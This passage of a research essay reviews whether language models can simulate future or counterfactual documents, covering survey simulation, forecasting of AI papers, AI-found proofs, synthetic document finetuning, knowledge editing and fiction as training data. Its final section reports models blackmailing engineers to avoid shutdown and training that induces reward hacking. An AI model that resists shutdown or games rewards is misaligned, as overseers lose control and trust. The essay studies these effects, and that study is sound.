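| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always answer consistently, so 79.5 per cent is a more realistic target than 100. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the score from demographic facts and that target.

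The full information also restored some of the missing variety. The simulated answers had 70 per cent of the spread of the real ones with demographic facts alone, and 87 per cent with the full information. Answers based on short self-descriptions agreed more with a demographic stereotype than with the actual person, while those based on the full information agreed slightly more with the person.

These results support Wang and colleagues' warning about labels, even for a model three years newer than theirs. But Park and colleagues found little loss of variety when they gave GPT-4o the same demographic facts, so the loss hasn't persisted in every model.

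The two studies of individuals probably got different results because they tested different kinds of prediction. Park and colleagues used surveys and interviews about people's lives and views to predict more answers of that kind. They estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues' studies covered new subjects, including hiring algorithms and luxury goods, for which answers to 279 personality questions may be of little help.

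Park's team also ran into this limit in games played for real money. The extra information didn't improve the predictions, which were no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report simulated results within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Both teams have commercial interests. Morris and colleagues' report comes from Verasight, a survey company, and Park and two co-authors founded a company that develops simulations of people.

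Predicting a group's average response to an experiment seems to be easier than predicting individual responses. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Park and colleagues' simulations also ranked the effects in five experiments almost correctly. But the simulated effects were typically about five times too large, or eight times when the simulations were given only demographic facts, so a researcher who used the simulations to plan an experiment would recruit too few people.

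In Park and colleagues' comparisons, participants' short self-descriptions led to slightly less accurate predictions than a list of demographic facts, which suggests that the model did not mainly need text by an insider. When the researchers had a model reduce each interview to bullet points, removing the participant's own way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the facts in the interview. In these tests, though, an assistant was predicting multiple-choice answers. A person's own words might matter more if the model had to write as that person.

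## Next year's research papers, written in advance

Research papers offer the closest available test of the 2022 plan, though over a much shorter time span, because predictions of next year's papers can soon be checked against the real ones. AI research suits the test because researchers post tens of thousands of papers a year, each with a date and a list of references. In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 97,820 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025 and tested how much of a paper a language model could predict from the work that came before it.

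### An abstract from three references

In the central task, the model reads the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that mattered most to a real paper, about three on average, then writes a title and abstract for that paper. The test papers all date from October 2024 or later. Other information, such as an author's citation count, is given as it stood when the paper came out, to keep later knowledge out of the prompt.

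Two abstracts can present the same idea in different words, so Ajith and colleagues had a language model rate their similarity from 1 to 10, a measure they call LACER. They first gave the model five worked examples. Each starts with a related earlier paper, scored 1, and ends with a paraphrase of the real abstract, scored 10. GPT-5 wrote the versions in between by changing one aspect at a time, such as the task or the type of model.

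Five of the researchers also ranked texts by similarity to the real abstracts of ten papers. LACER's rankings matched theirs about as closely as the researchers' rankings matched one another. Both figures were around 0.55, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Three older measures reached 0.27 to 0.40.

The table gives average scores for 1,000 papers from two different judges.

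| Text compared with the real abstract | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One of the paper's key references, unchanged | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Abstract by GPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.53 |
| Abstract by Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 | 4.55 |
| Abstract by o3 | 5.50 | 4.67 |
| Abstract by GPT-5 | 5.66 | 4.65 |
| Abstract by GPT-5.2 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 9.79 |

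A copy of one of the references scores more than 4 points, although the worked examples give such a text a 1. A score of 5 is therefore much less than halfway to the real paper. On a scale where a copied reference is 0 per cent and a paraphrase of the real abstract is 100 per cent, GPT-5's abstracts reach about 24 per cent with GPT-5 as judge and about 10 per cent with Claude as judge.

The choice of judge also affects how much progress we see. GPT-5 scores 0.92 points higher than GPT-4o in the first column but only 0.12 higher in the second. Ajith and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the judges, but much of this comes from the paraphrase, which both judges score near 10.

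Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the scores. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 5.71 on papers from the month before its training cutoff and 5.60 on those from the month after.

### What the prompt gives away

A prompt that lists a future paper's key references already reveals part of that paper, because somebody has decided that these references belong together. One test paper, from September 2025, finds a direction in a language model's internal activity to detect questions that a given text can't answer. Its references include a paper on how models internally represent unanswerable questions and another on how they represent true and false statements linearly, so the prompt already contains both halves of the idea.

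GPT-4o and an agent built on GPT-5 were given the same references, and the agent could also search the earlier literature. The agent's proposal, "Answerability Directions", scored 9, while GPT-4o's proposal, a system for handling questions with false assumptions, scored 4.

Revealing more of the reference list helped more than anything else the researchers tried. GPT-5 averaged 5.62 with about three key references, 6.45 with about ten, and 6.89 with the full list of about 35. Adding earlier papers by the same authors to the key references raised its score only from 5.64 to 5.72, and letting it search all the earlier literature raised it to 5.86.

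Someone who wants next year's papers today has no such list of references. Ajith and colleagues separately tested whether systems could predict one, giving them a paper's authors and date and asking for its key references. Only 6 or 7 per cent of the best systems' top guesses were right. The task is very hard because there are hundreds of thousands of earlier papers to choose from, but a real forecast would have to start by predicting the references.

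Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave their models no reference list, only a selection or summary of a field's papers up to a certain date. The models proposed five ideas, which a judge compared with the papers of the next three to four months. With a one-paragraph summary of recent work, GPT-4.1 produced at least one matching idea in 76 per cent of cases, and 30 per cent of all its ideas matched. The task is easier in one respect, because an idea can match any of the roughly 300 papers that a typical field produced in that time.

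### A year of invented papers

Ajith and colleagues also chained their systems together to simulate 365 days of research, starting with the papers that existed on 1 October 2024. For each day, the program drew the number of new papers and the size of each team from the previous year's figures. For each paper, it picked a first author, predicted the co-authors and chose references close to the team's recent work. GPT-5 then wrote the title and abstract. The finished papers joined the literature at the end of the day, so later teams could build on them. The researchers ran the simulation six times, generating about half a million abstracts.

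To measure variety, the researchers took 100 papers from each simulated month and used LACER to compare each one with its ten closest neighbours from the same month. The invented papers were consistently more alike than the real papers of that period. They also became less novel over the year when compared with everything written up to that point. This decline largely disappeared when the comparison included only papers from before October 2024. The invented papers stayed about as different from the older literature, but they increasingly resembled earlier invented papers.

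The simulated teams and reference lists were more varied than the real ones, so the loss seems to come from the abstracts GPT-5 wrote. But most of those lists probably combined references that no real team would have chosen together, and a model may fall back on generic ideas when its sources have little in common.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) suggests that odd reference lists aren't the main cause. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, the team gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works behind it. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the human researchers' ideas. The human researchers more often wanted to explain something, measure it or find out how widely it holds. The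 prompt may exaggerate the difference, because it included an instruction to look for gaps across the papers.

Varying the source papers might make the generated ideas more varied. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports that supplying papers makes ideas from the same set more alike, but that using different sets can widen the overall range. But the simulated year already had a separate reference list for each paper, and its abstracts still lacked variety.

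As the simulation went on, the share of papers in which one key reference cites another rose towards the real figure. It rose because invented papers had linked previously unrelated work, and later invented papers cited the same group. A simulated literature can therefore move closer to a real one on a particular measure while becoming less like it in substance.

### Training models to match later papers

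Only two models in the main comparison, both small, were trained specially for the task. They scored about 4.0, slightly less than a copied reference. Other researchers have had much better results from training.

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) narrowed the task to predicting a later paper's main insight from the two "parent" papers it combined. They collected about 17,000 examples from eight fields. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75 out of 10 for similarity to the real insight, and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about the same. On the judge's scale, that score means the prediction has the right topic but misses the paper's actual contribution.

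The researchers then trained the small model by reinforcement learning. It wrote eight insights for each pair of parents, a judge scored how similar each was to the real one, and the training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The trained model scored 35 per cent higher than Gemini 3 Pro, or roughly 6.4. It had trained only on papers about language technology but improved in all the fields tested. Training it to reproduce the real insights helped only slightly.

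The test papers are from the "future" only in the sense that they appeared after July 2023, later than the papers used in this training. Qwen3 dates from 2025, so its original training data may have included many of them.

The targets are also limited to ideas that combine two parents, because a language model selected each pair on the basis that a later paper had combined them. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models already propose too many combinations, and training on these targets could make them propose even more.

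In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write whole proposals, with a hypothesis, a method and planned experiments. They trained the models on 2024 conference papers and compared the proposals with papers from 2025. For each proposal, a program found the ten most similar later papers, a judge scored how well each one matched, and the highest score counted.

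Training raised the scores of three models by 4.6 to 10.6 per cent, with the largest gain in Qwen2.5-14B, which rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Here too, the prompt included the real paper's research question, which a language model had reworded to hide the answer. Without training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers, so most of the information useful to the untrained model was in the choice of question.

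### Whether a closer match is a better idea

Some evidence suggests that proposals that better match published papers are also better ideas. Three graduate students compared proposals from Wang and colleagues' trained model with proposals reconstructed from published papers. In 60 pairs, they preferred the model's proposal 25 times, the reconstructed one 25 times, and neither ten times. Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two of the model's proposals. One, a new way of prompting models to reason, improved accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.17 per cent, and the other gave good results for merging several models into one.

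In the study by He-Yueya and colleagues, people found the trained model's insights clearer than the original model's. A separate model that predicts which of two abstracts will get more citations picked the trained model's insights 68 per cent of the time. That predictor learned from citation records, so it may score highly anything that resembles a typical successful paper.

An idea can match many later papers just by being vague. "Somebody will use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning" would have been a safe prediction for any month of 2025. Li and colleagues found that 53 per cent of ideas from Qwen2.5-7B matched a later paper, compared with 30 per cent from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But Qwen's ideas were also broader. Rated without looking at the later papers, they scored 6.6 out of 12 for breadth, while GPT-4.1's scored 3.6. Across the ideas they rated, the broadest matched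 a later paper about 41 per cent of the time and the narrowest about 21 per cent. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of Qwen's lead came from breadth.

A simple control would be to also score each idea against papers from the months before the cutoff. An idea that matches as many old papers as new ones doesn't predict where the field is going.

Even a precise match is a limited measure of quality. Wang and colleagues warn that their score favours mainstream and incremental work, and that a strong, original proposal scores badly if nobody pursues it. Ajith and colleagues found that a paper's later citations made little difference to how well models could predict it, so a high score doesn't mean that a model has predicted an important paper.

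An exact match would still be valuable if it came decades early, as the 2022 plan intended. These tests use papers from only a few months or a year ahead, and having most papers that much sooner would save the field little time.

### What can be worked out now

An abstract also usually reports results. The GPT-5 agent's version of the September 2025 paper reports that its method reduces invented answers while still finding the right ones. Nobody had tested the method when the model wrote this sentence, so the finding is imagined. The idea may still be good, and the judge gave it 9 out of 10.

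Some of a future document's content is *derivable*, meaning that it follows from what people already know, even if nobody has worked it out. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. Other content is *event-dependent*, meaning that it reports or reflects things that haven't happened yet, such as an election result or the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built. Most papers contain both. A model might derive a method from the existing literature, but whether a particular team publishes it next March depends on funding, deadlines and what their rivals do.

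Computer experiments are between the two. Their results are often hard to predict by thought alone, but anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can obtain them now. In the *PRESCIENCE* study, for example, besides asking models to predict papers, the researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 twelve hours to improve their method for predicting co-authors. The agent did the research itself, repeatedly writing programs, testing them on past data and keeping the best. Its method scored 0.49 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.40 for the strongest of the researchers' simple methods.

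Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested several kinds of prediction separately, using 4,760 advances from eight scientific fields. When asked which of four approaches would succeed, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79 per cent of the time. When it had to propose an approach itself, its proposal was often feasible but only weakly resembled the real one, scoring 3.3 out of 10 for similarity. It also predicted that advances would come 9.5 months later than they did, on average. These results fit the distinction between what existing science can show, such as which approaches might work, and what depends on people, such as which approach they choose and when they publish.

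The same study reports that GPT-5.4 was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date. The model did hardly better on advances from before its training cutoff, which its training data might have covered. If knowing the outcome barely helps on these questions, a low score is weak evidence about forecasting ability.

### Proofs that nobody had written

When a future paper's result can be derived, a model can try to work it out and have a computer check it, rather than predict it. In autumn 2026, this approach produced results that mathematicians had sought for generations.

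One example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that it develops infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents had found such a case in three dimensions, resolving one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

According to OpenAI, different groups of agents tried different approaches. After a while, the company used its coding system, Codex, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output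 for the Navier–Stokes work.

According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that the AI used. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had heard about his unpublished progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied. Whoever deserves the credit, we would expect derivable content to build on existing methods, with the work being to find a combination that succeeds.

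On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps, including the surprising length of a chain of transformations that the argument depends on.

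The proof also shows how the two kinds of content differ. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi also quotes, noted that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. The mathematics could be worked out in 2026, but the date of its discovery was an event, and the forecasters missed it by about nine years. A user who asked a model that autumn for a paper dated 2035 might have matched the forecasters' date and still received no proof.

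It also matters much less who is supposed to have written a proof. A correct proof in a science fiction story is still correct, and Lean can check it whether the prompt said 2026 or 2050. The distinction between actual and imagined text matters most when readers can't check the content themselves, as with a report of an experiment or a description of public opinion.

### What became of the plan to request future papers

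AI laboratories now use models directly for research. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't succeed then, but it found a new partial result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, while Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean. Claude wrote the paper under the current date, about a result it had worked out itself.

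This is closer to the commenters' suggestion of many simulated present-day researchers working in parallel than to a post from 2050. OpenAI's agents could also build on their own earlier discoveries, at least over a few days. As in the proposed relativity test, no one had to get a model to write as if it were a later date.

Search and checking also change the safety argument. Wentworth feared that a hostile AI might be the real author of a paper from 2050. A proof that passes Lean is valid even if a hostile AI wrote it, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. But agents that search for solutions aren't imitating any particular researcher, so nobody can trust them for copying a trustworthy one.

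It is less clear how much alignment research can benefit. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Some alignment questions have checkable answers, such as whether a theorem about a learning procedure is true or whether a monitoring method catches known faults in an existing model. Others concern systems that don't exist yet. An agent could design a way to keep a future system honest and test it on today's models, but a 2031 paper reporting how well the method worked would need results from the future system itself.

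## Fiction and invented documents as training data

Papers from 2031 will exist one day, but there will never be papers from a world that stopped developing AI in 2000. Fiction set in other worlds and documents that developers invent and present as real can still serve as substitutes in a model's training data.

### A novel dated 2000

Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* came out in the United States in 1888, but its preface is dated 26 December 2000 and gives the address of a college in Boston. The supposed writer tells readers of 2000 how much life has improved since the nineteenth century. The story follows a man who falls asleep in 1887 and wakes 113 years later in a city without poverty or private business.

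The book is set in 2000, but nothing in it comes from that year. Its characters listen to live orchestras over telephone lines, as visitors to a Paris exhibition had done in 1881. They pay with "credit cards", which are pieces of pasteboard from which a clerk punches out the price.

A model can still learn a lot from such a book. It shows how a story presents a changed world to a stranger, and it gives a long example of reasoning from a premise, that the state is the only employer. For example, shop assistants have no reason to press customers to buy if nobody profits from the sale, and there is little work for bankers or lawyers if nobody owns a business.

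Bellamy's novel describes the consequences that a reformer of the 1880s expected. Several countries later put most of their economies under state control, and their shops became known for queues and shortages rather than the abundance he imagined. The comparison is imperfect because their circumstances differed from those in the novel. Still, their newspapers and letters are actual text about life under a similar premise, while the novel is imagined text, as Wentworth said of fiction in general in 2022.

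Some fiction writers have also made serious predictions. According to *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Arb Research, a research consultancy, scored those of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because all three had predicted developments somewhat like advances in AI, had thought hard about the future, and weren't famous merely for having been right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

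That verdict covers their nonfiction and may not apply to their stories, where plot matters more than probability. Asimov denied having any gift of prophecy. Big Issue retells his anecdote about "Everest", a story in which nobody ever reaches the summit. It appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so. A model can correctly learn from the story that people wrote such things in 1953, but it shouldn't learn anything about mountaineering from it.

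### Models that write alternate history

Researchers have tested for some years whether models can reason from a changed premise. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) introduced 29,849 examples in which one sentence of a short story changes and a model has to rewrite the ending to fit, changing only what the new sentence affects. GPT-2 and other models of the time generally failed to keep the whole ending consistent.

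In an informal trial described in *Alternate Histories and GPT-3*, Arbesman gave GPT-3 summaries of alternate histories and had it continue from new premises. In one premise, Jimmy Carter won re-election as US president in 1980, and GPT-3 had him broker a peace in Afghanistan. The Afghan fighters then formed the Taliban, and the United States overthrew them in 2001, as in real history, although an early peace might well have prevented the events that led there. In another premise, aliens invaded the Confederacy in 1862, and one version of the story ended with a Galactic Empire and a Rebel Alliance, both from *Star Wars*.

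*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) describes a much larger test with 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Many came from websites where people discuss alternate history or invented worlds. Six models wrote free-form answers. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims and checked whether the text supported each causal link between them. It also scored the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as staying true to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty.

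GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four scored between 52 and 56. Newer models would probably do better, since the scores closely followed the models' general ability. Among GPT-5.5's weaker answers, about half had gaps in the causal chain, and 14.5 per cent drifted from the premise, as GPT-3 did with the Taliban. For the other models, the rate of drift was 30 to 39 per cent.

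All six scored lower on history and society than on science and technology, perhaps partly because of how they worded their answers. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for causal questions, its score for causal links rose from 57 to 68 on history and society and fell from 73 to 64 on science, leaving history and society with the higher score.

The test measures whether an explanation is coherent, not whether it is true, as Wang and colleagues say. They did not set a correct outcome for any question, so a careful novelist could score very well.

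### Whether anything could be the right answer

Some answers about an alternate history are wrong. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, almost a year before Carter lost the 1980 election, so a history in which he wins it has to include the invasion. The laws of physics and the size of harvests also rule out some histories. The best answer would give each of the many remaining histories a suitable probability, but nobody can rerun the 1980s to count how often each occurs.

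Yakura and colleagues propose an experiment in which people would question two models that share a historical starting point but receive different information about what came next. The same problem arises here, because there is no record of the branch that never happened to check the answers against. They therefore don't claim that either model would represent a possible history, and suggest using the pair to study how the questioners react.

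Literary scholars have similar plans. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) proposes removing a writer such as Ursula Le Guin from a model's knowledge and comparing the science fiction it then writes with actual science fiction. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* describes a scholar studying how literature would have changed without some landmark book.

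Wilkens hasn't run this experiment, but he has tested whether GPT-5 can imitate existing fiction. It wrote 1,400 opening chapters in the style of prize-nominated novels, each based on a short biography of an invented author. For 1,200 of them, the prompt also told the model to write as if it were a given year between 2005 and 2016. Giving a year made no measurable difference. Average similarity was 0.580 between two dated chapters, 0.581 between two undated ones, and 0.580 between a dated and an undated one. Real prize novels from before and after 2011 hardly differed either, so there may have been little change for the model to imitate.

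Wilkens acknowledges that no current method makes a model behave as if it had never been trained on a text. Leaving Le Guin's books out of the training data wouldn't be enough, because her influence survives in the books of writers who read her. Correcting for that would require knowing what those writers would have written without her, which is what the experiment is supposed to reveal.

### Training a model on an invented fact

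Developers can also produce the missing documents. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they train a model further on machine-written documents that treat an invented fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this works. One of its invented facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

The method starts with a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, including the fact's background and some of its consequences. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It comes up with ideas for each kind, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.

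The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train an existing assistant, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text, using the same kind of loss as in pre-training. Each invented document begins with a marker that the model isn't trained to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the model brings up the invented fact when answering unrelated questions.

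They then test what they call *belief depth*, meaning how far the model treats the invented fact like one it learned in pre-training. For example, they ask it to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They tell the model that it was just trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also have a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Finally, the researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones.

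The invented facts fell into four groups:

| Kind of invented fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived challenges, and the strictest probe missed all of them |
| A false event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived challenges, and the strictest probe missed three of five |
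| A plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but the strictest probe detected it |
| A contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way, and the strictest probe detected it |

The success with later events is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had picked surprising real events and invented versions in which those events didn't happen, so the model often leaned towards the false version before any training.

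The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, and the law even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when researchers showed the model a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the error. Longer reasoning didn't usually weaken the effect of the invented facts. In tests of six facts on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

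An ordinary prompt that asserted a fact worked well in practical tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine prompting with synthetic document finetuning. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each preceded by a tag that states the fact, so that the model learns to treat the tag's contents as true. This is close to the separate input for observations that Jermyn imagined in 2022. When challenged, the model held to the facts better than with a plain prompt, but not as well as with synthetic document finetuning.

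One of the probes also picked up signs of who had written the documents. It detected invented facts partly through internal activity that normally accompanies hypothetical scenarios and a lack of activity linked to ordinary text. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than real web pages do. A writer who knows that a fact is new treats it as remarkable, just as a modern novelist overemphasizes Victorian piety. Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves the fact, but a more capable model might use such signs to work out that the documents were fabricated.

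### Editing a fact inside the model

Instead of writing thousands of documents, a developer can change the model's weights directly. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, made this approach well known in 2022. It treats one layer of the model as a memory. The layer multiplies a list of numbers *k*, which stands for a subject such as Marie Curie, by a table of weights *W*, and the result *Wk* helps the model recall that she discovered radium. To make the model say krypton instead, ROME works out the result *v* that would produce that answer and changes the table:

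W<sub>new</sub> = W + (v − Wk) c<sup>T</sup>, with c chosen so that c<sup>T</sup>k = 1

Multiplying W<sub>new</sub> by *k* gives exactly *v*. For a subject whose numbers *k*′ are unrelated, c<sup>T</sup>k′ is close to zero and the result hardly changes. This protects other facts but also limits how far the edit spreads. The question "Who discovered krypton?" has krypton as its subject, not Marie Curie, so the model may still name the chemists who really discovered it.

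In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the related facts that should change and leaves the others alone. For example, if an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to another team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may have to change too. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent on these tests.

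The methods did worst on the logical consequences of edits to well-known subjects, which have the most facts attached. With ROME, the model GPT-J got 53.8 per cent of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Newer models still have this problem. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied MEMIT, a successor to ROME, to popular subjects and reported that LLaMA-3 got 19 per cent right and Qwen2.5 got 6 per cent.

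Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better than editing the model's weights. For LLaMA, it scored 29 points higher on average than the editing method ROME. The model can therefore infer many of a fact's consequences when the prompt states the fact, even though editing its weights doesn't make it do so.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that editing a fact in a language model leaves the old fact in place but overrides it with a stronger signal, to which later layers attend too strongly. When they switched off between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the edited layer's weights, the old answer again became more likely than the new one in 68 to 82 per cent of edits. Switching off the same weights also worked for facts they hadn't used to find those weights.

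An edited model may have learned a shortcut, giving its new answer regardless of what the question means. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models on the opposite of the question used in the edit. For example, a model edited to say that somebody speaks English shouldn't answer "English" when asked which language that person doesn't speak. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of current editing methods comes from such shortcuts.

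Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method, on their invented facts. They had to split each universe context into single sentences that the method could handle. The edits often established one aspect of the fact but not a consistent picture of the world around it.

### Where the consequences come from

An edit gives the model a new fact without its consequences, and the model mostly fails to infer them. Training on synthetic documents works much better, partly because the documents spell out many of the consequences. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the universe context instead of varied documents, the model applied the fact less well to related questions. But people and a language model in the actual world wrote those documents. If someone wrote 40,000 papers from a safer world with calm, well-funded institutes, a model trained on them could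 learn to write more like those institutes, but it would learn only what Claude or its users imagine such institutes would discover.

The false law of gravity shows how badly the imagined consequences can go wrong. Slocum and colleagues mention that the law leaves open whether a year on Earth would have a different length, and that the universe context can settle such questions. Physics gives a harsher answer. For a planet of mass *m* and angular momentum *L*, with an attraction of k/r³ at distance *r*, the energy that governs its distance from the sun is:

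V(r) = L²/(2mr²) − k/(2r²) = (L²/m − k)/(2r²)

Under the real law, the two terms shrink at different rates, and their sum has a lowest point where a planet can settle. Here they shrink at the same rate, so there is no lowest point, and the slightest disturbance to a circular orbit sends the planet into the sun or away from it. A textbook from a world with this law couldn't describe an ordinary Earth, because the Earth wouldn't have stayed in orbit long enough for anyone to write the textbook.

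But the same example supports the best reply to the whole objection. We can work out what would happen to that world's planets without any document from it, because the equations for how forces move things also apply to forces that don't exist. If a model learned equally good rules for how institutions, incentives and ideas produce research, it could derive the consequences of a safer world in the same way, even if no training document came from there. People do this less precisely when they plan a new law.

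This reply is right that missing documents don't make the task impossible, but how well a model can do it depends on the rules the model has learned. Experiments have tested the rules for orbits over a huge range of cases, while the known cases of research institutes may fit several rules, as the citation example showed. In the pandemic study, GPT-2 missed the lockdowns and emergency payments, but a modern model with no knowledge of 2020 might do far better. Researchers could test this by implanting only the news of the virus in such a model and comparing the consequences it derives with what happened.

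A premise implanted through invented documents, like one stated in a prompt, also leaves open how it came about. If the premise is that AI development stopped in 2000, the cause might be a war. Developers can rule that out by adding a treaty to the documents as the cause, but then they have chosen another part of the world themselves.

### Stories about AI that change how AI behaves

Documents about AI can have a strong effect on a model even if they contain no knowledge of the future. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discuss whether Claude tends to reward-hack, or get a high score by some trick instead of doing the task as intended. The texts didn't demonstrate any such tricks, but training on them increased or decreased the models' reward hacking, depending on the documents. The researchers describe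 the work as preliminary.

Developers can use the effect deliberately. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pre-training and the training that teaches a model good behaviour. They trained the model on synthetic documents about its specification, the developer's account of how it should behave. Two models given identical training afterwards could end up with different values if their documents described different specifications. The method also substantially reduced harmful actions by models working as agents.

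*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier tests that put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. Some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, which can look like something from science fiction. If an assistant is a character that a predictive model has learned to continue, as Marks and colleagues argue, then the model may have learned that character partly from stories about rebellious computers. The experiments with synthetic documents make this plausible, but they used texts written for the purpose, so they don't show how much ordinary novels and films contribute.

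Such an effect is not evidence that the stories are accurate, because the documents work by changing the model they describe. Hu and colleagues could push behaviour in either direction by changing the documents, and opposite descriptions of the same model can't both have been true beforehand. The Boston of 2000 imagined in an 1888 novel could only come about if other people built it, and they built a different city. But a story about an AI that resists being shut down can end up in the training data of a real AI and make it slightly more likely to resist. That would bring the story closer to the truth, even though its author knew nothing about the future.
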